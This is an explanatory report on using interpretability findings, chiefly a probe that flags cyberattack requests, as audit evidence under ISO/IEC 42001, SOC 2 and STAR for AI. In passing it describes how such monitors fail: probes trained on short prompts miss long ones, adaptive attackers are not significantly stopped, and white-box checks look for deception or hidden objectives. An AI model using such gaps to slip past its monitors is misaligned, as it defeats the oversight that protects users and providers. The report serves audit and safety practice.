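# Interpretability Findings as Audit Evidence in Security Certification

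## Audit evidence and interpretability: the terms needed

Security certification lets a supplier show customers that it protects its systems and their data. An independent auditor checks the supplier against published requirements, and the supplier can show buyers the resulting certificate or report. Companies that sell access to AI models do this under several schemes, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI; SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's controls; and STAR for AI, a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Interpretability research studies what happens inside AI models. Its findings could in principle serve as evidence in these audits, but people disagree about whether they should.

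Suppose a provider wants to stop people from using its language model to plan cyberattacks. Its engineers have built a probe, a filter that reads numbers from inside the model while the model processes a request and raises an alarm when those numbers resemble the ones that known attack requests produce. The provider gives its auditor a short summary of the test results: the probe caught 96% of attack requests and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It asks the auditor to count this result towards its certificate. The figures are invented, but the filter is realistic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that led to probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini, Google's main language model.

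### What an auditor does

An auditor starts from a claim and a benchmark. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria, which are the requirements used as a reference. Without criteria, an auditor cannot judge whether the provider's 96% is a pass or a fail. If the provider's policy requires it to test the probe before each release, the summary is relevant to that criterion. If a scheme set a maximum share of missed attacks, both the figure and how the provider obtained it would matter.

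The most exact definitions of audit evidence come from financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its rules do not govern AI certificates, but the concepts in its standard *AS 1105* can also be applied to them. *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts the company's claims. There must be enough of it, and it must be relevant and reliable. The greater the risk, the more evidence the auditor needs, but more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality.

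Relevance is the relationship between the evidence and the claim. It depends partly on whether the procedure tests the claim directly and partly on timing, so a probe test from March on an older version of the model has limited bearing on the version that customers use in October. Reliability depends on where the evidence comes from and how the auditor got it. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than a company's internal material, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through others. The provider's own two-page summary would initially be rated low on both source and access.

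Four procedures recur in what follows. Inspection means examining records or physical assets, such as the log of the probe test. Inquiry means questioning knowledgeable people. Under the PCAOB's rules, the answers of company staff can never by themselves support a conclusion that a control (a measure the company takes to reduce a risk) works. Reperformance means that the auditor independently repeats something company staff did first, which here would mean running the probe again on the test prompts. Sampling means applying a procedure to some of the items in a population in order to judge the whole population. An auditor may also select items because they look suspicious, but the PCAOB does not count that as sampling and does not allow the auditor to project the results onto the rest.

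At the end, the auditor reports a conclusion with a stated degree of assurance. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), an affiliate of the US accountants' institute, describes the "reasonable assurance" of a full examination as high but not absolute. A review is less extensive and gives only limited assurance. US accountants also offer agreed-upon procedures, which the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) lists alongside examinations and reviews. In this third service, the accountant carries out specified steps and reports the results without giving an opinion.

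### Certificates, attestations and registries

Standards bodies and accountants use the word "attestation" differently. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), it means any formal statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of requirements. Certification is an attestation by an independent third party, while a company that makes the statement about itself issues a declaration. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for a practitioner's report on another party's subject matter or assertion, as O'Reilly's *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements* summarises the US rule. SOC 2 is an attestation in the accountants' sense. It produces a signed opinion on a company's statement about its own controls, and the phrase "SOC 2 certified", which vendors often use, is strictly speaking incorrect.

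A public registry is a list that anyone can consult. An entry may be based on an outside audit or only on the company's answers to a questionnaire, so readers have to check which.

The object of the certificate matters as much as its type. ISO/IEC allows certification of products, processes, services, organisations and persons, but a certificate for one does not extend to another. Management-system certification, the kind available under ISO/IEC 42001, confirms that an organisation runs a defined set of processes, not that anything it makes has a given property. Under the rules for certification bodies, as set out by the accreditation body IAS (2021), a certified client's statement on packaging must not imply in any way that the product itself is certified. The statement must name the client, the type of management system, the standard and the certifier. A model provider with such a certificate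 may therefore advertise how it manages AI but may not, on that basis, advertise its model as safe.

Some critics think that certificates of this kind leave out what the public cares about. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a labour organisation, responded to a request for comments from NTIA, a US government agency, by saying that certifications generally establish only whether developers followed a promised set of guidelines, often written by the developers or their industry. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) similarly said that audits should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations as well as its governance controls.

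### What interpretability methods produce

A language model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while customers use the model. To predict the next word of a text, the model combines the text with the weights and computes intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Activations change with every input and come without labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. An interpretability finding is a claim about the model's internal workings based on its weights or activations.

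To check such a claim, an auditor needs to do more than query the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also inspect the weights and activations and retrain the model. It also describes an intermediate arrangement, "de facto" white-box access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. With only black-box access, the auditor in the opening case could read the probe summary but could not reperform the test.

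**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations. Engineers collect example prompts with labels (attack or harmless), record the activations at one layer of the model, and fit the classifier to the labels. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, a prompt of $n$ tokens, or word fragments, yields activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the probe computes

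$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\Big).$$

Fitting sets the numbers $w$ and $b$, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If $s$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack. For example, a prompt might score 0.91 against a threshold of 0.80. A high score shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the model uses that information.

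**Activation patching.** This method tests for use by intervening. A standard exercise gives the model the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". The analyst also prepares a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". An experiment takes three runs of the model, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains: one on each sentence, and a third in which the analyst replaces the activation of a single component with its value from the other run. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the resulting score for component $k$ as

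$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{corrupted run, with } k \text{ patched}) - F(\text{corrupted run}),$$

where $F$ measures the behaviour, for instance the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". If $F$ is −3 on the corrupted sentence and −1 after the patch, the component scores 2, and the analyst takes this as evidence that it contributes to the behaviour. The patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Already the analyst has several choices to make: the corrupted sentence, the direction of the patch, the measure $F$.

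**Circuits.** A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that an analyst claims produces a behaviour. Analysts usually find one by patching, which yields a list of these parts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers use as a test bed. A typical circuit for the Mary-and-John task contained about 200 of them.

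**Sparse autoencoders.** A single component of a model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, from which it can rebuild the original activations. Most features are zero for any given input, so the output is a short list of active features with their strengths. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) calls the features "candidate building blocks" of the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" as examples of feature labels. A person or another model supplies such labels, usually after looking at the inputs that activate the feature, so each label is an interpretation too. Lan and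 colleagues warn that a feature may also fail to activate in some cases where its concept is present.

### The roles and forms of a finding

The auditor in the opening case could use the probe summary in two ways. It could serve as a process record, which is evidence that the provider carried out a planned activity. For this, the auditor needs the date, model version, test set and sign-off, and can compare them with the provider's procedure. The summary could also support a model-property claim, which is a statement that the model has or lacks some feature, such as a hidden objective or activations that reliably indicate an attack request.

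A finding can be strong evidence in one role and weak evidence in the other. For example, the provider may have run the test exactly as its policy prescribes, but on prompts that look nothing like what attackers send. Kramár and colleagues report that probes fitted to short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, and that even their improved versions did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. In those circumstances, a record of a 96% score would be accurate but would not show that the probe stops attackers.

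Findings also come in different forms, which affect what an auditor can examine. For example, a monitor running in production, like the Gemini probes, is a control in the auditor's ordinary sense because it acts on each request and can leave a log. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the probe's result in clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a second language model. In their tests, this approach needed the second model less than 10% of the time and missed fewer attacks than that model did alone. However, a good laboratory score does not show how an alarm will perform. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a score of 0.998, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of the two classes, did not establish that a monitor was identifying malicious content.

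A one-off test result describes only the model version tested, not later versions. Developers publish such results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For example, one Anthropic system card includes white-box analyses of model internals, among them a large-scale check of activations on transcripts from training.

An explanation of a mechanism describes how the model arrives at a behaviour, typically as a circuit, and it goes furthest beyond the data. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Its example is the best-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. The researchers who found this circuit patched ten components without stating whether the model could reach its answer by other routes.

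| Form of finding | What it can show as a process record | What it would have to support as a model-property claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor in production | The probe ran on every request in the audit period, and staff followed up its alarms | The model's activations separate attacks from harmless requests in real traffic |
| One-off test result | Staff examined this version for signs of deception before release, as the policy requires | This version does not have a hidden objective |
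| Explanation of a mechanism | Analysts traced the behaviour by a documented method and filed the result | The model produces the behaviour through these components and by no other route |

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Auditors and interpretability researchers both want results that hold up when checked, and there are two kinds of check. A finding is repeatable if the same procedure with the same settings gives the same result. It is reproducible if another competent analyst, making their own defensible choices, reaches a compatible result. Auditors aim for something like reproducibility in their conclusions. ISO's principles are meant to enable auditors who work independently to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances.

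Whether the probe's results can be reproduced depends on what counts as "the same settings". Anyone who runs the finished probe on the stored prompts should get the stored scores. Fitting a new probe from a different random starting point may not give the same scores, because Kramár and colleagues found large differences between such attempts, which they used to their advantage by fitting many probes and keeping the best.

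The gap is wider for circuits. Mahale searched for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, each setting taken from a published implementation, and converted every circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in the late layers. 73.2% of pairs of analyses led to different statements. Fixing the random seed, which determined the choice of test prompts in this study, lowered this figure only to 73.1%, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it to 59.4%. The study covers only one small model and one task, but an auditor who repeated any one of these analyses with the provider's script and settings would have got the provider's circuit back, with no sign that a second analyst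 might place the behaviour at the other end of the model.

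## What ISO 42001 and SOC 2 auditors examine when the service is an AI model

ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 auditors mostly examine how a company manages its work. They read documents, interview staff and review logs. Neither scheme requires them to rerun an analysis of a model's activations, so they would receive the probe summary from the opening case as one record among many.

### The management system under ISO/IEC 42001

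ISO 42001 dates from December 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. A company that wants the certificate decides which of its AI systems the management system covers, adopts an AI policy, assesses the risks of those systems and their effects on people and societies, and selects controls to treat the risks. It must then use internal audits and management reviews to check that the management system works.

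ISO 42001 leaves most of the content to the company. Manimbo (2026) writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard neither regulates what AI systems produce nor prescribes particular techniques. Manimbo, who leads AI services at the audit firm Schellman, adds that organisations can choose the scope of their certification. A buyer therefore has to check whether a provider's certificate covers the model on sale.

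Annex A of the standard lists 38 reference controls in nine groups, from AI policy and impact assessment to data and suppliers. In *ISO 42001*, Sigman (2025), also of Schellman, lists compliance with all 38 as a certification requirement, but the annex lets companies omit some and design others. A company first determines which controls its risks require, then checks its list against the annex for anything it missed. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists every necessary control and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.

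The provider in the opening case could enter its probe there as a control of its own. It would then have to implement the probe, monitor whether it works, and consider corrective action if the results fall short. According to a note to the standard's definition of a control, controls may not always have the effect their owners assume.

Certification has two stages. In stage 1, which usually lasts a day or two, the auditor reads the scope, the policies, the risk and impact methods and the statement of applicability, and checks whether the design meets the standard. Stage 2 typically follows four to twelve weeks later and tests whether the system operates as designed. Tamura (2025), in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, puts this stage at three to nine days or more, and Sigman at one to three weeks. The certificate is valid for three years. The auditor returns in the second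 and third years for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the initial audit and often covers only a sample of the Annex A controls. A full recertification audit starts the next cycle.

This calendar suits an organisation better than a model. A provider may replace its model several times in three years while the certificate stays valid, and an auditor who examined the probe test in the first year may leave the testing control out of the second year's sample.

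### Records of testing, documentation and use

Control A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation, which roughly means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. The company must define and document its testing measures and specify criteria for using them. A test plan with release criteria, and the system's results against them, would satisfy the control. Under the implementation guidance in Annex B, a company can also document how it chose its test data, how well the data represent the intended use, and which error rates it accepts. If the system misses the criteria, the company should reconsider the intended use or manage the deficiency another way.

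In Teleport's *ISO 42001 Evidence*, a certified ISO 42001 auditor suggests that evidence for the testing control include an automated test run, the computing environment it used, a list of the people and programs that had access at the time, and the activity logs from the same hours. None of this evidence concerns what the test measured. The auditor rejects access reviews that do not show who carried them out, when, and against what source. According to the auditor, companies fail because a control ran and nobody kept proof, because the proof cannot be traced to a person or a time, or because the control never existed. "I cannot give credit for what I cannot see," the auditor writes. Teleport sells software that manages access to computer systems, which probably explains why access logs are so prominent in the list.

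In one of the auditor's cases, a company had deployed an AI tool that sent users a daily status report, and on the day the auditor looked, the report made no sense. The finding concerned the lack of review rather than the bad output, since nobody had the task of checking the report before it went out. The auditor would expect this to count as a major nonconformity in a certification audit. The company could have closed the finding without changing the model, by having an engineer or the data science team check each report.

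Under control A.6.2.7, the company decides what technical documentation users, partners, supervisory authorities and other audiences need, and supplies it in a suitable form. An auditor would look for that decision, the documents, and management's approval of them. Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, which is identical to the international text, lists possible contents, including error rates, robustness, design choices, and verification and validation records. The list does not include an explanation of how the trained model arrives at its outputs, though a company could add one.

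ISO 42001 lists explainability as an objective that companies may adopt. It means explaining the important factors behind a result to the people concerned, in a way they can understand. A bank could meet that objective by telling a loan applicant which facts counted against the application, without anyone examining the model's activations.

### Evidence, sampling and competence in the ISO rules

ISO/IEC 42001 does not define audit evidence and refers to ISO 19011, ISO's auditing guidelines. The 2018 edition of the guidelines defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. It also states that auditors have limited time and will usually work from samples. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for bodies that certify management systems, also requires auditors to gather information by appropriate sampling and verify it, using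 methods that include interviews, observation of activities and review of records. An auditor could observe an engineer running the probe. The rules would allow the auditor to run it too but do not require it.

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as 42006, supplements the rulebook for AI. It has clauses on auditors' technical competence, outside technical experts and how long an audit should take. BSI's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the British edition, explains that the competence criteria are there because this certification market is new. The only clause whose title mentions sampling covers which sites to visit when an organisation has several, not how to choose among a model's inputs or features.

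An earlier draft of ISO/IEC 42006 included the "comparability and reproducibility of certificates" in its scope, while the final draft refers to the competence, consistency and reliability of certification bodies. Both versions are meant to ensure that different certifiers treat similar organisations alike. Certifiers could fully agree that a provider follows its testing procedure even if analysts disagree about the model it tested.

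A certification body could bring an interpretability researcher into stage 2 as a technical expert to supply knowledge that the auditor lacks. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, technical experts advise the audit team and work under an auditor's direction. The researcher might notice that the probe's test prompts are all short, or that the engineers fitted fifty probes and reported the best. The audit team can turn such an observation into a nonconformity only if it finds a requirement that the provider has breached.

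### The SOC 2 examination

For a SOC 2 report, a company's management describes its system and asserts that its controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. These Trust Services Criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses which other categories to add. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* traces the criteria to COSO, a general framework for internal control that starts with leadership and ethics and moves on to risk assessment. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, the current version is the 2017 criteria with "points of focus" from 2022. Points of focus illustrate what a criterion may involve, and a company does not have to meet each of them.

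A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the provider's description of its system is fair and the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. Suppose the provider released six model versions in a year and its policy requires a probe test before each release. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would look at the policy and how the provider has put it into effect. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also select some of the six releases and check that each had a test result before someone approved it.

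The rules for the accountant's work are in the attestation standards. AT-C 205 supplements the general rules of AT-C 105 with requirements for examinations, including SOC 2. AT-C 105 allows an accountant to take on an engagement only if suitable criteria exist, and it sets four tests for them:

- relevance: the criteria bear on the subject matter
- objectivity: they are free from bias
- measurability: they permit reasonably consistent measurement, in numbers or in words
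- completeness: they do not omit factors that could reasonably affect the decisions of the people who will use the report

The AICPA wrote the Trust Services Criteria to meet these tests for controls over information systems. They contain nothing specific to AI governance, as Sigman notes, though a company can include AI controls where they serve an existing criterion.

Accountants may also use specialists, but they remain responsible for the opinion. AT-C 205 requires an accountant who does so to evaluate the specialist's competence, capabilities and objectivity, to understand the field well enough to set the task, and to judge whether the work is adequate for the purpose. An accountant who hires someone to check a circuit therefore still needs some basis for deciding that the check was good enough.

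A SOC 2 report can also cover additional criteria, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Another set came in October 2026, when the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a joint certification. It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a separate standard for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call the certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Added criteria are the most direct way to bring a claim about a model into a SOC 2 report, but they must also pass the four tests.

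The AICPA's other recent work on AI would change little for the probe. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that accountants are well placed to evaluate AI systems because of their independence and credibility. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a practice aid from October 2026 that deals with AI in financial reporting and in the auditors' own tools, not with SOC 2. The AICPA has also proposed new Trust Services Criteria with points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring and prompt manipulation, but they would apply only to engagements from 31 December 2027, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

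### One probe report in both schemes

Suppose the provider's policy requires engineers to test the probe on 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts before each release, and to hold back the release if the probe misses more than 5% of the attacks. The report for the latest version shows that the probe caught 480 of the attacks and wrongly flagged five harmless prompts. The head of security signed it two days before release. Auditors under both schemes can use this report, and the logs the probe later produces in use, as evidence in several places.

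| Where the evidence enters | What the auditor would want to see | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | The policy, the test log, the model version and the signature | The provider tested this version as planned |
| ISO/IEC 42001, technical documentation (A.6.2.7) | An approved document that gives the probe's error rates and known limits | Customers received the information the provider had decided they need |
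| ISO/IEC 42001, monitoring and event logs (A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8) | Alarm logs and the tickets that staff opened in response | The probe ran in production and staff acted on its alarms |
| SOC 2, change management criterion | Test results for a selection of the year's releases, each dated before approval | The provider tested changes before it released them |
| SOC 2, system monitoring criterion | Alarm logs and tickets from across the audit period | The provider watched for attacks and followed them up |

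In every row, the report serves as a process record. The auditor compares the 96% only with the provider's own limit. If the probe had caught 93% of attacks and the provider had released the model anyway, without explanation, an ISO auditor would have grounds to report a nonconformity. The same 93% would have passed if the policy had allowed the probe to miss 20% of attacks.

The choice of measure matters as much as the limit. The guidance on monitoring in ISO/IEC 42001 gives the example of a company that decides on the F1 score and sets a value for its system to reach. This score combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

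$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FP$ the number of harmless prompts flagged and $FN$ the number of attacks missed. On the provider's test set the probe scores $960/(960+5+20)$, or about 0.97. Now suppose that only one real request in a thousand is an attack. Among 100,000 requests the same probe would catch 96 of 100 attacks and wrongly flag 999 harmless requests, which gives $192/(192+999+4)$, or about 0.16. A provider that sets its target at 0.90 passes on the first set and fails badly on the second, with the same probe and the same error rates.

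An attentive ISO auditor could object to the first test set, because the Bureau of Indian Standards text includes guidance that assessment methods should reflect actual operation and use as closely as possible. But companies may modify the guidance in Annex B, and they don't have to justify leaving parts of it out. So the objection would probably lead only to a suggestion for improvement, unless the provider had promised representative test data in its own procedures.

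The SOC 2 auditor meets the problem earlier, at the choice of criteria. The model-property claim that the model's activations reliably separate attack requests from harmless ones is not measurable as a criterion, because two accountants could set different thresholds for "reliably" and defend both. A measurable criterion would be that the probe misses no more than 5% of the attacks in a named test set at a stated threshold. This is still incomplete, because a customer who relies on the report would want to know about long prompts and about attackers who adapt to the probe, the two weaknesses that Kramár and colleagues found. Its objectivity is also questionable if the provider picks the test set after seeing how its probe performs.

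Processing integrity, an optional SOC 2 category, covers whether processing is complete, valid and accurate, but auditors judge this against the company's own objectives and commitments. If a provider promises customers a probe with a 5% miss rate, the auditor has a figure to check but no outside standard for how to measure that rate.

The website State of AI quotes April 2026 guidance from the audit firm Linford & Co that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around an AI system but not on its output. The same page places model safety and alignment entirely outside the scope of SOC 2. This seems right as an account of current practice, but it goes too far as a claim about what accountants can ever attest to, because AT-C 105 is not limited to controls. The Journal of Accountancy cites an analysis in which 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information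 in 2023 had obtained outside assurance over at least part of it. Such information includes measured quantities like greenhouse gas emissions, which accountants can examine because there are published rules for calculating them. Interpretability has no comparable rules for deciding when a probe, a circuit or a feature label is good enough, and no specialist can make up for that within a single engagement. ISO/IEC is drafting guidance on verification and validation that covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, but its stated scope does not mention interpretability.

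### When the company rents its model

Many companies that seek these certificates sell access to a model they did not build. Suppose a software firm offers a customer-service assistant that sends each question to another company's model over the internet. The firm writes the instructions, adds filters and stores the conversations. Its auditor can examine all of that but not the model's weights or activations, because the firm itself has only black-box access to the model.

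Under ISO/IEC 42001, the firm's duties then concern its supplier. Control A.10.3 requires the firm to have a process for ensuring that what it buys fits its approach to responsible AI, and A.10.2 requires it to allocate responsibilities between the parties. According to the guidance, the firm should weigh the risk that each supplier poses, obtain adequate documentation, and require corrective action if the model does not perform as intended. A small customer can hardly make a large provider retrain a model, so it might add a filter or switch suppliers instead. The auditor would look for the contract, the risk assessment and the provider's documents, which might include the probe report or a sentence summarising it. Teleport's list for this control is of little help because it covers suppliers' access to the client's systems, whereas this firm sends its data to the supplier.

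SOC 2 auditors have to decide what kind of supplier an AI provider is. Qadar AI's *SOC 2 and AI* treats AI providers as vendors and counts it as a gap if one receives customer data without a documented risk assessment. The AICPA has a further category, the subservice organisation, for suppliers whose controls a company relies on to meet its commitments to customers. EY says online software and cloud systems often belong in this category, though it is writing about SOC 1, the related report on controls over financial reporting. A rented model that answers every customer question seems to belong there too.

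If the provider is a subservice organisation, the firm can choose between the inclusive method and the carve-out method. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the provider's relevant controls, so the provider has to cooperate and make its own assertion. Under the carve-out method, the report leaves those controls out and lists the ones the firm assumes the provider has in place. The auditor then tests how the firm monitors the provider, often by checking that someone at the firm read the provider's own SOC 2 report and followed up any exceptions.

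Under the carve-out method, the provider's engineers run the probe test, the provider's auditor checks that they ran it, an employee of the firm reads that auditor's report, and the firm's auditor checks that the employee read it. The provider's auditor may have left out the probe's 96% score, since a SOC 2 report describes tests of controls and need not include it. By the time the firm's customers receive their report, the provider may also have moved the service to a newer model.

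A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers holds the weights, so its auditor could have a specialist rerun a published probe or fit a new one. But the firm may know very little about how the developer trained and tested the model. It could produce its own interpretability finding and still have no process record for that earlier work.

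## What the STAR for AI cloud registry asks of model providers

A firm that rents its model can look up the model's provider in STAR for AI, a public registry that the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) runs. STAR for AI builds on the ISO and SOC 2 audits and adds AI-specific controls, which CSA publishes as the AI Controls Matrix. Several of these controls concern the model itself, so interpretability findings are more likely to be included here than under ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 alone. CSA's auditing guidelines mention explainability tests by name, but they don't help an auditor decide whether a test's result is right.

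### The levels, and how Level 2 changed

At Level 1, a company fills in the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire about how it implements the matrix, and the registry lists the result. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes this level as a self-assessment without a third-party audit. The current questionnaire has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows a company to answer "yes" even when a control has minor gaps, as long as it documents them with remediation plans and target dates.

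The company can also have Valid-AI-ted, a CSA service, score its answers. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reports that the original version, for cloud providers, uses large language models to review the answers. A passing score adds a badge to the listing. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the badge for AI services means the self-assessment met benchmarks for completeness, clarity and governance maturity.

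Level 2 requires an outside auditor. A company can reach it through ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, through ISO/IEC 42001, or through both. The certifier assesses the matrix as part of the ISO audit, under Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026). The certifier also scores how well the company manages each area of controls, using a maturity model from Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026). Alternatively, an accountant can add the matrix to a SOC 2 examination, using the scope and criteria in Cloud Security Alliance's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026). CSA also appears to expect a Valid-AI-ted questionnaire on every Level 2 route.

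When Level 2 opened on 20 November 2025, a company needed only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. An accredited certifier had audited the company's management system, but only software had to check its answers about the matrix. CSA called this an initial version. The March 2026 rules made the matrix part of the audit, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026), released in October, requires the auditor rather than the company to submit the certificate. Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* still describes Level 2 as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate plus a scored questionnaire, so a buyer who relies on secondary guides may misread a listing.

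The date of an entry matters for the same reason. Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 on the day it opened, so they qualified under the old rules. The Cloud Security Alliance reported in October 2025 that Anthropic was among the first companies to post an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the registry. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) lists Anthropic among the companies with submissions but names only Microsoft and Zendesk as having Level 2. A Level 1 entry gives buyers a provider's description of its own controls. The badge means that the description also passed an automated check, and a Level 2 entry under the current rules means that an auditor also assessed the controls against the matrix. None of these entries certifies that the model has a particular property.

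### From the list of models to the test records

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) writes separate guidelines for each role in the AI supply chain. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers companies that develop, train and distribute models, and lists the auditor's steps for each control.

These steps are often more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. The provider's probe would fall under AIS-09, the control for filtering inputs. The auditor confirms that the defences cover manipulated tokens, code injection, several languages and media other than text, and that the provider regularly attacks its own model with new techniques. If the provider had tested its probe only on short English prompts, an auditor could cite these steps to object, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would probably only make a suggestion. But AIS-09 sets no limit on the share of attacks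 the probe may miss.

A&A-05 covers the provider's audit process. In one step, the auditor determines whether the provider has formalised and documented its technical audits, such as red teaming (deliberate attacks on the model to find its weaknesses) and explainability tests. A written procedure and a file of reports would satisfy this step even if two of the reports contradicted each other. The auditor also checks that past audit results are traceable and that the provider tracks its remediation work. Under the next control, A&A-06, the auditor verifies that the provider retested any model it had corrected. A bad explainability result can therefore lead to remediation and retesting, but only once someone has recorded it as a finding.

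The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists evidence for providers to keep for these audits: model documentation, training datasets, inference logs, security configurations and output validation tests. The list is open-ended, so a provider could add a probe report or a circuit analysis, but CSA does not mention either.

AIS-04, on secure development, contains the clearest instructions on sampling. The auditor first obtains a complete inventory of the models that the provider developed or modified during the audit period, and checks it against training logs, code repositories and deployment records. If the inventory lists 38 models but the deployment records show 41, for example, the auditor asks about the missing three before choosing a sample. This makes it harder for the provider to leave out a model it doesn't want examined.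 For each model in the sample, the auditor then confirms that adversarial testing, privacy evaluations and bias assessments took place before release.

This is sound audit practice, though the auditor has to choose the sample size. The sample consists of whole models, and AIS-04 has no step for sampling a single model's inputs or activations. If a provider has only one large model, that model is the entire population, and the auditor can only check that the required tests are on file.

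Testing is much more direct under the guidelines for CCC-07, which covers monitoring for unexpected changes. The auditor introduces artificial faults into a sample of models, such as synthetic changes in behaviour or inconsistent model files, and checks whether the provider's monitoring catches them. If the probe is part of that monitoring, the auditor could send it 50 known attacks and count the alarms instead of relying on the provider's summary. Under the guidelines, monitoring should detect the simulated problems accurately, so if the probe raised 46 alarms, the auditor would have to decide whether that was accurate enough.

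### Explainability as a governance control

Two controls deal with explainability directly. Under GRC-13, a provider decides how much explainability its service needs and communicates the decision. The auditor checks that the requirement reflects legal and ethical obligations and the consequences of errors, and that the provider has a documented process for choosing algorithms based on that requirement. The last audit step concerns the transparency of the "Application Provider", which is a different role in CSA's scheme. Similarly, the steps for a model security control on file formats address companies that orchestrate AI services. CSA seems to have adapted parts of these steps from its guidelines for other roles, so an auditor will have to work out what they mean for a model provider.

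Under GRC-14, the provider evaluates and documents how explainable its service is. The auditor looks for a standardised evaluation before release, and CSA gives SHAP, LIME and feature attribution as example methods. These estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. A "feature" here is a part of the input, such as a word or a customer's income, not a feature found by a sparse autoencoder.

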